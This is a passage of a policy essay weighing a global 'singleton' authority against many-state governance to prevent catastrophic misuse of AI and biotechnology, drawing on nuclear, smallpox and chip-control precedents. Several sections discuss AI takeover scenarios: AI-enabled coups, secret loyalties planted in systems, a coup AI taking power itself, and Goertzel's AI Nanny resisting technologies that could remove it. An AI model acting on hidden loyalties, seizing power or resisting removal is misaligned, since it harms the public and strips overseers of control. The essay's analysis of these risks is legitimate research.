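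The opposite danger is that rivals attack a power that seems about to dominate them, as the declining state does in Fearon's model. They may attack even if they are wrong about its prospects. States already launch preventive attacks on weapons programmes. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. The UCDP counted eight conflicts between states that year, the most since its records begin in 1946, so an attempt at world domination would start when such conflicts are already unusually common.

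Caplan instead expects trading blocs to turn gradually into political unions and eventually merge. This route would be much safer, but it might take centuries, and the argument for a singleton is most urgent if a dangerous technology arrives within decades.

### Seizing power with AI

Dictators have always needed soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and both can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers moved slowly, and legislators got into the parliament and voted down the declaration within hours.

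Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. They consider systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Their summary for Forethought, a research organisation, names the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt such a coup. It describes three ways AI would help them. An AI workforce loyal to one leader could replace the people who might have refused to help. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others adopt for their armies or ministries. A few officials could also gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems and use them to plan a takeover.

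Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several other parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. Using multiple suppliers resembles the separation of powers, since a plotter would have to corrupt several independent systems.

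However, sharing powerful systems more widely could make other kinds of misuse easier, because more actors would have the means. The risk is manageable if only a legislature, a court and a few closely supervised companies gain access, but not if the general public does too.

Readers of the report also noted that a plotter who relies on AI to seize power has to trust it completely, and can't easily use other people to control it because they might resist the coup. The attempt might therefore give power to the AI instead. AI systems that reliably refused to help with a coup would be the best protection against both a human and an AI takeover, but somebody has to decide what counts as a coup, and an incumbent government might define it as any challenge to its rule.

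This work implies a faster route to permanent tyranny than Caplan considered, since a loyal AI workforce would solve the succession problem he described and replace the sceptics in the party. It also implies that distributed governance among many states is not safe from that outcome, because a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could be the first step towards dominating the rest.

### Deterrence by sabotage

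Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to prevent such dominance in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligent AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state knows that the others can do this, none should try.

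The proposal would preserve several powers without a world government. But it differs from nuclear deterrence because a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everybody can see, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, based on a guess about how close the rival is.

Suppose that being dominated would be as bad as a major war. A government that compares only these two dangers gains from sabotage if

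*p* × *s* > *e*,

where *p* is the chance that the rival's project will lead to domination, *s* is the chance that sabotage will stop it and *e* is the chance that sabotage will start a war. If *p* is 20 per cent and *s* is 50 per cent, the government should accept a risk of war of up to 10 per cent. If its spies wrongly put *p* at 60 per cent, it will accept a risk of up to 30 per cent. Better information about rival projects would therefore make the arrangement safer, and states might have to let in inspectors to provide it.

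Critics have focused on these uncertainties. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned in 2025 whether states could tell when a rival was close to a decisive lead, and whether attacks on data centres would stay limited. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* that states would need clearer and earlier red lines, because waiting until an AI system was rapidly improving itself might leave too little time to act. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required perfectly clear red lines.

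Past cases also suggest that the effects of sabotage may not last. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret weapons programme. Large data centres are harder to hide than laboratories, but a state that expected sabotage could spread its computers over many sites or bury them.

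### The trade-off in numbers

The choice between a singleton and a world of many states depends on how likely each is to lead to disaster and how bad that disaster would be. Suppose that a world of many states has a 0.2 per cent chance of a misuse catastrophe each year, and that a singleton cuts this to 0.02 per cent but adds a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of permanent tyranny. If the tyranny would be *k* times as bad as the catastrophe, the expected yearly harm, as a percentage of the catastrophe's harm, is 0.2 without the singleton and 0.02 + 0.1*k* with it.

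If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, the singleton has the lower expected harm, at 0.12 compared with 0.2 for the world of many states. If tyranny is twice as bad as catastrophe, the singleton's expected harm rises to 0.22, which is slightly higher. The two are equal when tyranny is 1.8 times as bad (*k* = 1.8). Over a century, the world of many states has an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe, while the singleton has an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe or tyranny, with tyranny much more likely.

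Nobody knows any of these inputs, and modest changes to them reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | The singleton is better if tyranny is less than |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 times as bad |
| Misuse risk among many states is 0.4% | 3.8 times as bad |
| Misuse risk among many states is 0.05% | 0.3 times as bad |
| The singleton's tyranny risk is 0.3% | 0.6 times as bad |
| The singleton's tyranny risk is 0.03% | 6 times as bad |
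| Many states also have a 0.05% risk of permanent tyranny | 3.6 times as bad |

Caplan's estimates offer a rough check on the tyranny risk. His 25 per cent works out to about 0.03 per cent a year if a single world government exists for the whole of the next thousand years, or about 0.1 per cent a year if it exists for only 300 of them. But his figure is itself a guess, and it covers only tyrannies that last at least a thousand years.

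The value of *k* is partly a moral question. Most people would survive a catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold and could rebuild. People could not recover from a permanent tyranny, so anyone who cares about the distant future may judge it many times worse. If the catastrophe were human extinction, *k* might be below 1, though Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction.

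Harm from the transition could outweigh everything else. With the original figures and equally bad outcomes, the singleton reduces expected harm by 0.08 percentage points a year. If creating it carried a 10 per cent chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, the singleton would need 125 years to make up for that risk. Waiting ten years to learn more about the inputs would add only 0.8 percentage points to expected harm, as long as the misuse risk didn't rise sharply in the meantime.

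## Designs for an authority limited to dangerous technology

Nobody has created a partial singleton, but governments have given international bodies some control over the smallpox virus, nuclear material and the spread of weapons to non-state groups. None of these bodies can overrule a great power, so they are better evidence of how a limited authority operates without force than of how it would use force if it had it.

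### Smallpox stocks

After smallpox was eradicated, governments agreed that only two laboratories would keep the virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a Russian state centre called VECTOR in Siberia. The WHO committee responsible for the virus has a very narrow remit. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, it oversees all research on the live virus, the sharing of its DNA with other researchers and the safety inspections of both sites.

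The committee depends entirely on the two host states. Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports that the WHO planned to have the stocks destroyed in 1993, but the United States and other rich countries pressed for a delay. Governments approved "temporary" retention in 1996 and extended it in 1999 and 2002, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center. Texas Tech University's *64th World Health Assembly Gives Smallpox a Temporary Stay of Execution* reports that governments endorsed destruction in 2011 but put off choosing a date. In 2024 governments endorsed keeping the virus, with a review planned by 2029.

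Inspectors are supposed to visit each laboratory every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The pandemic probably accounts for much of that gap, but a gas explosion that damaged a building at VECTOR in September 2019 would have been a good reason to visit. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026) but let inspectors into the Atlanta laboratory three months later. They found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a follow-up plan (WHO, 2026). Inspections therefore continued after one of the two host countries left the WHO, but only because that country chose to cooperate.

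Other stocks of the smallpox virus may exist. CIDRAP's *Decades-old smallpox samples turn up in federal lab* describes how staff at the US National Institutes of Health found old vials labelled "variola" in an unused storage room in 2014. American officials have long suspected that a few countries kept secret stocks. Guarding the known samples may also matter less than it did. Scientists quoted by The Scientist in 2014 argued that advances in biotechnology had made it doubtful that anyone could ever destroy the virus for good.

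### Nuclear safeguards and Resolution 1540

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits nuclear material. States declare what they have, and inspectors count it, seal it and film it. The agency aims to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb within about a month if the material is directly usable, and within a year if it would need much more processing.

Auditing declared material can't reveal a separate, secret programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run one while passing IAEA inspections. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states may decline to sign it. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that IAEA monitoring applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have never submitted to anything as invasive.

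The agency's board can find a state in breach and report it to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The board found Iran in breach in June 2025, the day before Israel began its attack, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The bombing left inspectors knowing much less about where the material was.

Security Council Resolution 1540 addresses the people whom treaties between states tend to miss. The Council adopted it in April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. It requires every state to make it illegal for non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the relevant materials. No state had to ratify the resolution, so on paper it covers every state.

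In practice, a committee reads reports that states write about themselves, but it can't inspect laboratories or punish states that do nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding that 94 per cent of countries have no national oversight of dual-use biological research, which could also serve harmful ends. The resolution doesn't demand exactly this oversight, but the figure shows how little a universal duty can change when poor or uninterested governments have to carry it out.

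### A club, a ceiling or a monopoly

The most detailed proposals for stronger bodies concern AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a non-proliferation club, verified limits on everyone and an international monopoly.

In the club, which they call NPT+, a few powers develop the technology, agree on norms for using it and keep it from everyone else, but share some of its economic benefits with them. They think this is the most feasible option because it leaves the strongest states in place. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first did. Tracking goods between countries is less intrusive than inspecting what happens inside them.

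The club does not police its own members, so Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it sufficient only if the incentive to take risks levels off. This happened with nuclear weapons, because another warhead was worth little once each superpower could survive a first strike and retaliate. If each advance in AI remains valuable enough to justify the risk, members will keep taking risks.

Verified limits would bind the great powers too. They work only if other states can discover a violation and stop it before the violator gains a decisive advantage. If a violator needs 12 months to gain that advantage, detection takes five and the response takes four, the defenders have three months to spare. If better methods let the violator finish in six months, the defenders are three months too late. Methods can improve quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research in which the computing power needed for a given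 result in computer vision halved every six months. At that rate, after three years a fixed ceiling on computing power would permit systems that originally needed 64 times the permitted amount. A ceiling might even encourage cheating, because it would keep several rivals close to a breakthrough, whereas a clear leader could be careful without losing its lead.

A monopoly would revive the idea behind the Baruch Plan. One international body would control an essential input, such as the supply of advanced chips, and anyone else who built a large system would violate the agreement. Other research could stay decentralised. If the United States and Europe pooled their resources, the body might get so far ahead that nobody else would try to catch up.

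Such a lead would discourage a race between states, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent misuse. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that if even modest AI can help someone develop a biological weapon, the world would need some form of global verification as well as a lead. The monopoly's other major weakness is that some states could capture it and exclude the rest from its benefits.

### An agreed halt

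In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments prepare now to halt dangerous AI development, even if they don't halt it yet. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the current course of AI development. Their "Off Switch" would consist of the laws, technology and institutions needed for a worldwide halt, which could last decades. It would have several levels so that governments could respond differently to human misuse than to an AI system out of control.

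They rate this plan against three alternatives. In one, the US government races to build superintelligence and dominate the field. In another, governments regulate lightly, perhaps while investing heavily in defensive technology. In the third, states restrain one another by threatening sabotage.

| Scenario | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Medium |
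| US national project | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are only the judgements of people who advocate the first option. Three very different arrangements, including one with no common authority, all get a low rating for risk of misuse. If that is roughly right, the case for an international body depends less on preventing misuse than on avoiding the wars and tyrannies that other ways of preventing it might bring.

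Barnett and Scher reject light regulation mainly because foreign states could steal models or secrets and because companies would race one another. They also expect companies to release very capable models that anyone can use, and doubt that defensive technology can offset the danger, since biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Their own plan has a related weakness, because a halt enforced through large data centres would do little about models that people had already downloaded. They ask what level of proliferation would make an Off Switch infeasible.

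They also leave open who would control the switch, naming the US government, the Security Council and a coalition of states as possibilities. The Security Council could not halt a project that a permanent member wanted to protect, while US control would amount to dominance by a superpower. Barnett and Scher favour a multilateral treaty with the same obligations for everyone, and think careful design could limit the risk of authoritarian abuse.

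### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) imagines giving this authority to an AI system somewhat more intelligent than humans, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent dangerous technology while people worked out how to create greater intelligences safely. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance.

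Goertzel grants that this would "sort of" require a world government, created either by cooperation among the strongest states or by one party acting without permission. The machine would also help to abolish disease and scarcity, so its remit isn't limited to dangerous technology. One of its goals is to stop technologies that threaten its ability to pursue its other goals, presumably including any that could remove it. By the definitions used here, it is a full singleton, although a temporary one.

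The expiry date is less reassuring than it sounds, because after at most 200 years the machine would hand over the world to a more intelligent AI, not to a human institution. The journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), also allows for a machine that permanently prevents such an AI from being created.

Goertzel responds to the objection that power corrupts by arguing that this is a fact about human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue fixed goals has no reason to become greedy. But it could still misread those goals, and he admits that this problem has no perfect solution. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more basic difficulty, which is that making the Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems it is supposed to give people time to solve. *Narrow AI Nanny* proposes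 less intelligent software, which would be easier to control, but describes the result as a global surveillance state. The people running that software would then need to be restrained.

### A chokepoint in one country's hands

An authority could control a scarce input without a treaty or a superhuman machine. Advanced chips are a suitable input because large numbers of them are hard to hide and few companies can make them. A single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

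The United States already uses this chokepoint, most recently through a chip-licensing rule of November 2026. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how its earlier export controls worked. Because companies throughout the chip supply chain depend on American design software, the US government could threaten to cut off any that broke its rules. It also restricted exports of ASML's machines to keep the most advanced chips from China.

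Such controls can slow a rival, but they target particular countries rather than misuse in general. American firms face no such limit, and the controls serve commercial and military rivalry as well as safety. They also give China a strong reason to develop its own chips and design software, which would eventually remove the chokepoint. The licensing office affects foreigners most, but only American courts, legislators and voters can restrain it.

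| Arrangement | Coverage | Timely interception | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox repositories | Two declared stocks | Poor; visits years apart | Strong, because it relies on consent |
| IAEA safeguards | Good for declared material outside the nuclear powers | Can detect within weeks, but cannot stop a state | Strong |
| Resolution 1540 | Every state on paper, uneven in practice | Depends on national police | Weak committee, but a Council with few limits |
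| Non-proliferation club | Outsiders only | Slows the spread | Poor over its members |
| Verified limits or Off Switch | Good if all major powers join | Good if detection outpaces violation | Depends on who decides |
| International monopoly | Good at the frontier, poor below it | Good while a key input stays scarce | Poor if a state captures it |
| Light rules with defensive technology | Poor against freely available models | Limits harm instead of intercepting | No central power to abuse |
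| AI Nanny | Nearly complete | Fastest, if it works | None that people could enforce |
| US chip licences | Foreign buyers of advanced chips | Slows rivals, but does not stop an attempt | Domestic checks only |

No arrangement does well on all three tests. Existing bodies are easy to restrain because they are weak, and most proposals that would cover great powers depend on safeguards nobody has tried at that scale.

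### Would a narrow mandate stay narrow?

The history of Resolution 1540 gives some support to Caplan's warning that a limited agency could grow into a political union. Before the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council mostly responded to particular conflicts. It then began to impose general laws on all states, without any amendment to the UN Charter giving it this role. In 2004 India was among the states that objected to the Council acting as a legislature.

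Mandates can also shrink. During the Cold War, Western states restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a strict committee called CoCom. When the threat faded, they replaced it with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. This is a counterexample to the claim that international bodies always expand, but it is weak evidence about a body with its own means of coercion, because CoCom's members could stop cooperating.

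The reach an authority needs depends largely on the technology. Inspecting smallpox stocks requires access to two buildings, while inspecting AI requires access to data centres that also serve banks, hospitals and armies. Barnett and Scher admit that it may be hard to tell dangerous uses from harmless ones. A charter could prohibit only a short list of acts, but the information gathered to enforce it would be useful for many other purposes. An authority over pathogens in a few high-security laboratories is therefore much less likely to expand beyond its mandate than one over general-purpose computing.

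### Strong enough to restrain, weak enough to be restrained

An authority able to force the United States or China to give something up might effectively be a full singleton, limited only by its charter.

One reply is that the authority could be stronger than any one state but weaker than several together. Suppose four powers each have a strength of 10. An authority with a strength of 15 can defeat any one of them, and any two of them can defeat it. Now suppose one power grows to 30. The authority needs more than 30 to restrain it, but then the other three, with a combined strength of 30, could not defeat the authority. A partial singleton is therefore possible only while power is fairly evenly spread. Even this is too optimistic when states have nuclear weapons, because a state that would lose a war could still destroy its opponent's cities.

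Deudney's solution avoids a contest of strength. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) explains that he would put the most destructive weapons under control systems that require several separate authorities to agree. Each authority could block the use of the weapons but none could use them alone, so no one would hold a central arsenal. This is the best answer to the objection because a power to block is much less dangerous than a power to command. But it assumes that the great powers have already put their weapons under shared control. Someone would still have to persuade or coerce a state that refuses to do so or builds new weapons in secret.

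As a cruder check on an AI monopoly, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest building its data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. This would make the monopoly easy to stop if it exceeded its authority, but it would also give a state that wanted to break the rules an obvious first target.

### Keys, deadlines, rotation and audits

The internet's address system is a working precedent for splitting control among several key-holders. Since 2010 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, has kept the system's master signing key at two sites in the United States. At least three of the seven key-holders assigned to a site must normally attend before staff can use the key, and anyone can watch online. Nobody is known to have misused it. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed one session by several days, which would matter far more in an emergency.

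For AI, researchers are exploring whether large training runs could require keys from several governments. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's network than to their own. Rivals would also have to examine the mechanism in order to trust it, and what they learned could help them interfere with it. The two smallpox laboratories do not have split control, because each holds a complete stock and doesn't need the other's consent.

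Sunset clauses have a mixed record. The 1993 deadline for destroying the remaining smallpox virus stocks failed because the holders had to destroy them themselves and didn't want to. The committee for Resolution 1540 began with a two-year mandate, which the Security Council has extended to 2032. By contrast, three US surveillance powers introduced in the years after September 2001 lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to renew them after many extensions. A deadline seems to work best when powers end automatically unless someone acts, but automatic expiry can also end a useful authority. An authority that needs renewal every five years, with a 90 per cent chance each time, has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals.

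There is less evidence for rotation, and no group of rivals has ever taken turns controlling an arsenal. On the IAEA's 35-seat board, elected countries serve for two years, but 13 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the leading ones keep theirs year after year. Rotation on the board therefore mostly restrains the members with the least power to abuse.

Public audit has at least made failures visible. Anyone can read the WHO's inspection reports and see how long VECTOR went without a visit. But publishing the reports didn't close that gap, and a body that deals with dangerous knowledge could not publish everything. Audits are probably most useful when the authority's powers expire automatically, because the findings would then reach people who have to decide whether to renew them.

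### How such a body might arise

Jebari and Adler argue that several leading theories of international relations predict a "world system of governance", meaning global institutions that settle disputes, reduce the risk of war and make cooperation much easier. The term covers both a world state and a dense union of independent states.

Realists hold that states put survival first because no authority stands above them. After 1945, some realists concluded that nuclear weapons had made this order untenable. James Burnham predicted in 1947 that the world would get either an empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons or the destruction of civilisation. John Mearsheimer, a more recent realist, expects neither. He thinks that oceans make global conquest too difficult, and that institutions mostly reflect the interests of strong states, which won't submit to institutions that serve their rivals. Jebari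 and Adler reply that modern fleets, drones and cyberweapons have made oceans less of an obstacle. They leave liberal theorists to answer the objection about institutions, which is the more serious one for a body founded by agreement.

Constructivists give more weight to ideas such as honour and status. Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable because people and groups want others to recognise them as equals. A group that others treat as inferior will resist, and suppressing it takes a lot of resources. The dominant group is also dissatisfied, because respect from people it considers inferior means little to it. Mutual recognition is therefore more stable, but any state can still withdraw it. In his view, only a world state could make recognition a right, so every other arrangement eventually breaks down. Wendt guessed that a world state would take about 200 years to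 form.

Even if Wendt is right that a world state will form, it may form too late. At the 0.2 per cent yearly risk used in the earlier illustration, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 200 years is 33 per cent. His argument also leads to a full singleton rather than a limited authority, and it depends on groups denied recognition being able to keep resisting, which advanced surveillance might change.

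Liberal theorists expect trade, institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war becomes almost unthinkable, as it has within the European Union. Jebari and Adler point out that world trade grew from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. But nearly all of that growth came before the 2008 financial crisis, so the trend is a poor basis for predicting steady progress.

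The theories' agreement also supports a limited authority less strongly than it appears to. Wendt's world state, the liberals' union and Deudney's shared controls are different institutions, and only Deudney's is designed around a particular danger. All three mainly concern war between states. Jebari and Adler think terrorists are unlikely to cause extinction, so they say little about how a world system would stop a lone attacker.

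A shock could bring change sooner. The Khan affair led to Resolution 1540 within three months, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol within six years. In both cases governments agreed on new duties but not on a body that could enforce them against a great power. Barnett and Scher warn that people often draw different lessons from the same event, and that governments may respond with a superficial fix. They recommend preparing plans beforehand. A larger shock might produce a stronger institution, but its founders would be frightened and in a hurry, and so more likely to design its safeguards badly.

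Agreement may be easier before any shock, while nobody knows who will win the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a state unsure of its prospects has reason to accept limits that protect the losers, and loses that reason once it is clearly ahead. They also suggest starting with a small group of states. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, began with the G7 countries and now has 40 members.

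Companies could in principle slow development before governments require it, since a few of them do most advanced AI development, but competition law makes this difficult. In September 2026 AI companies faced an antitrust suit over their support for slowing development. Whatever the courts decide, the threat of such suits makes a voluntary pause riskier for the companies that join it. A legal limit would not require competitors to reach an agreement.
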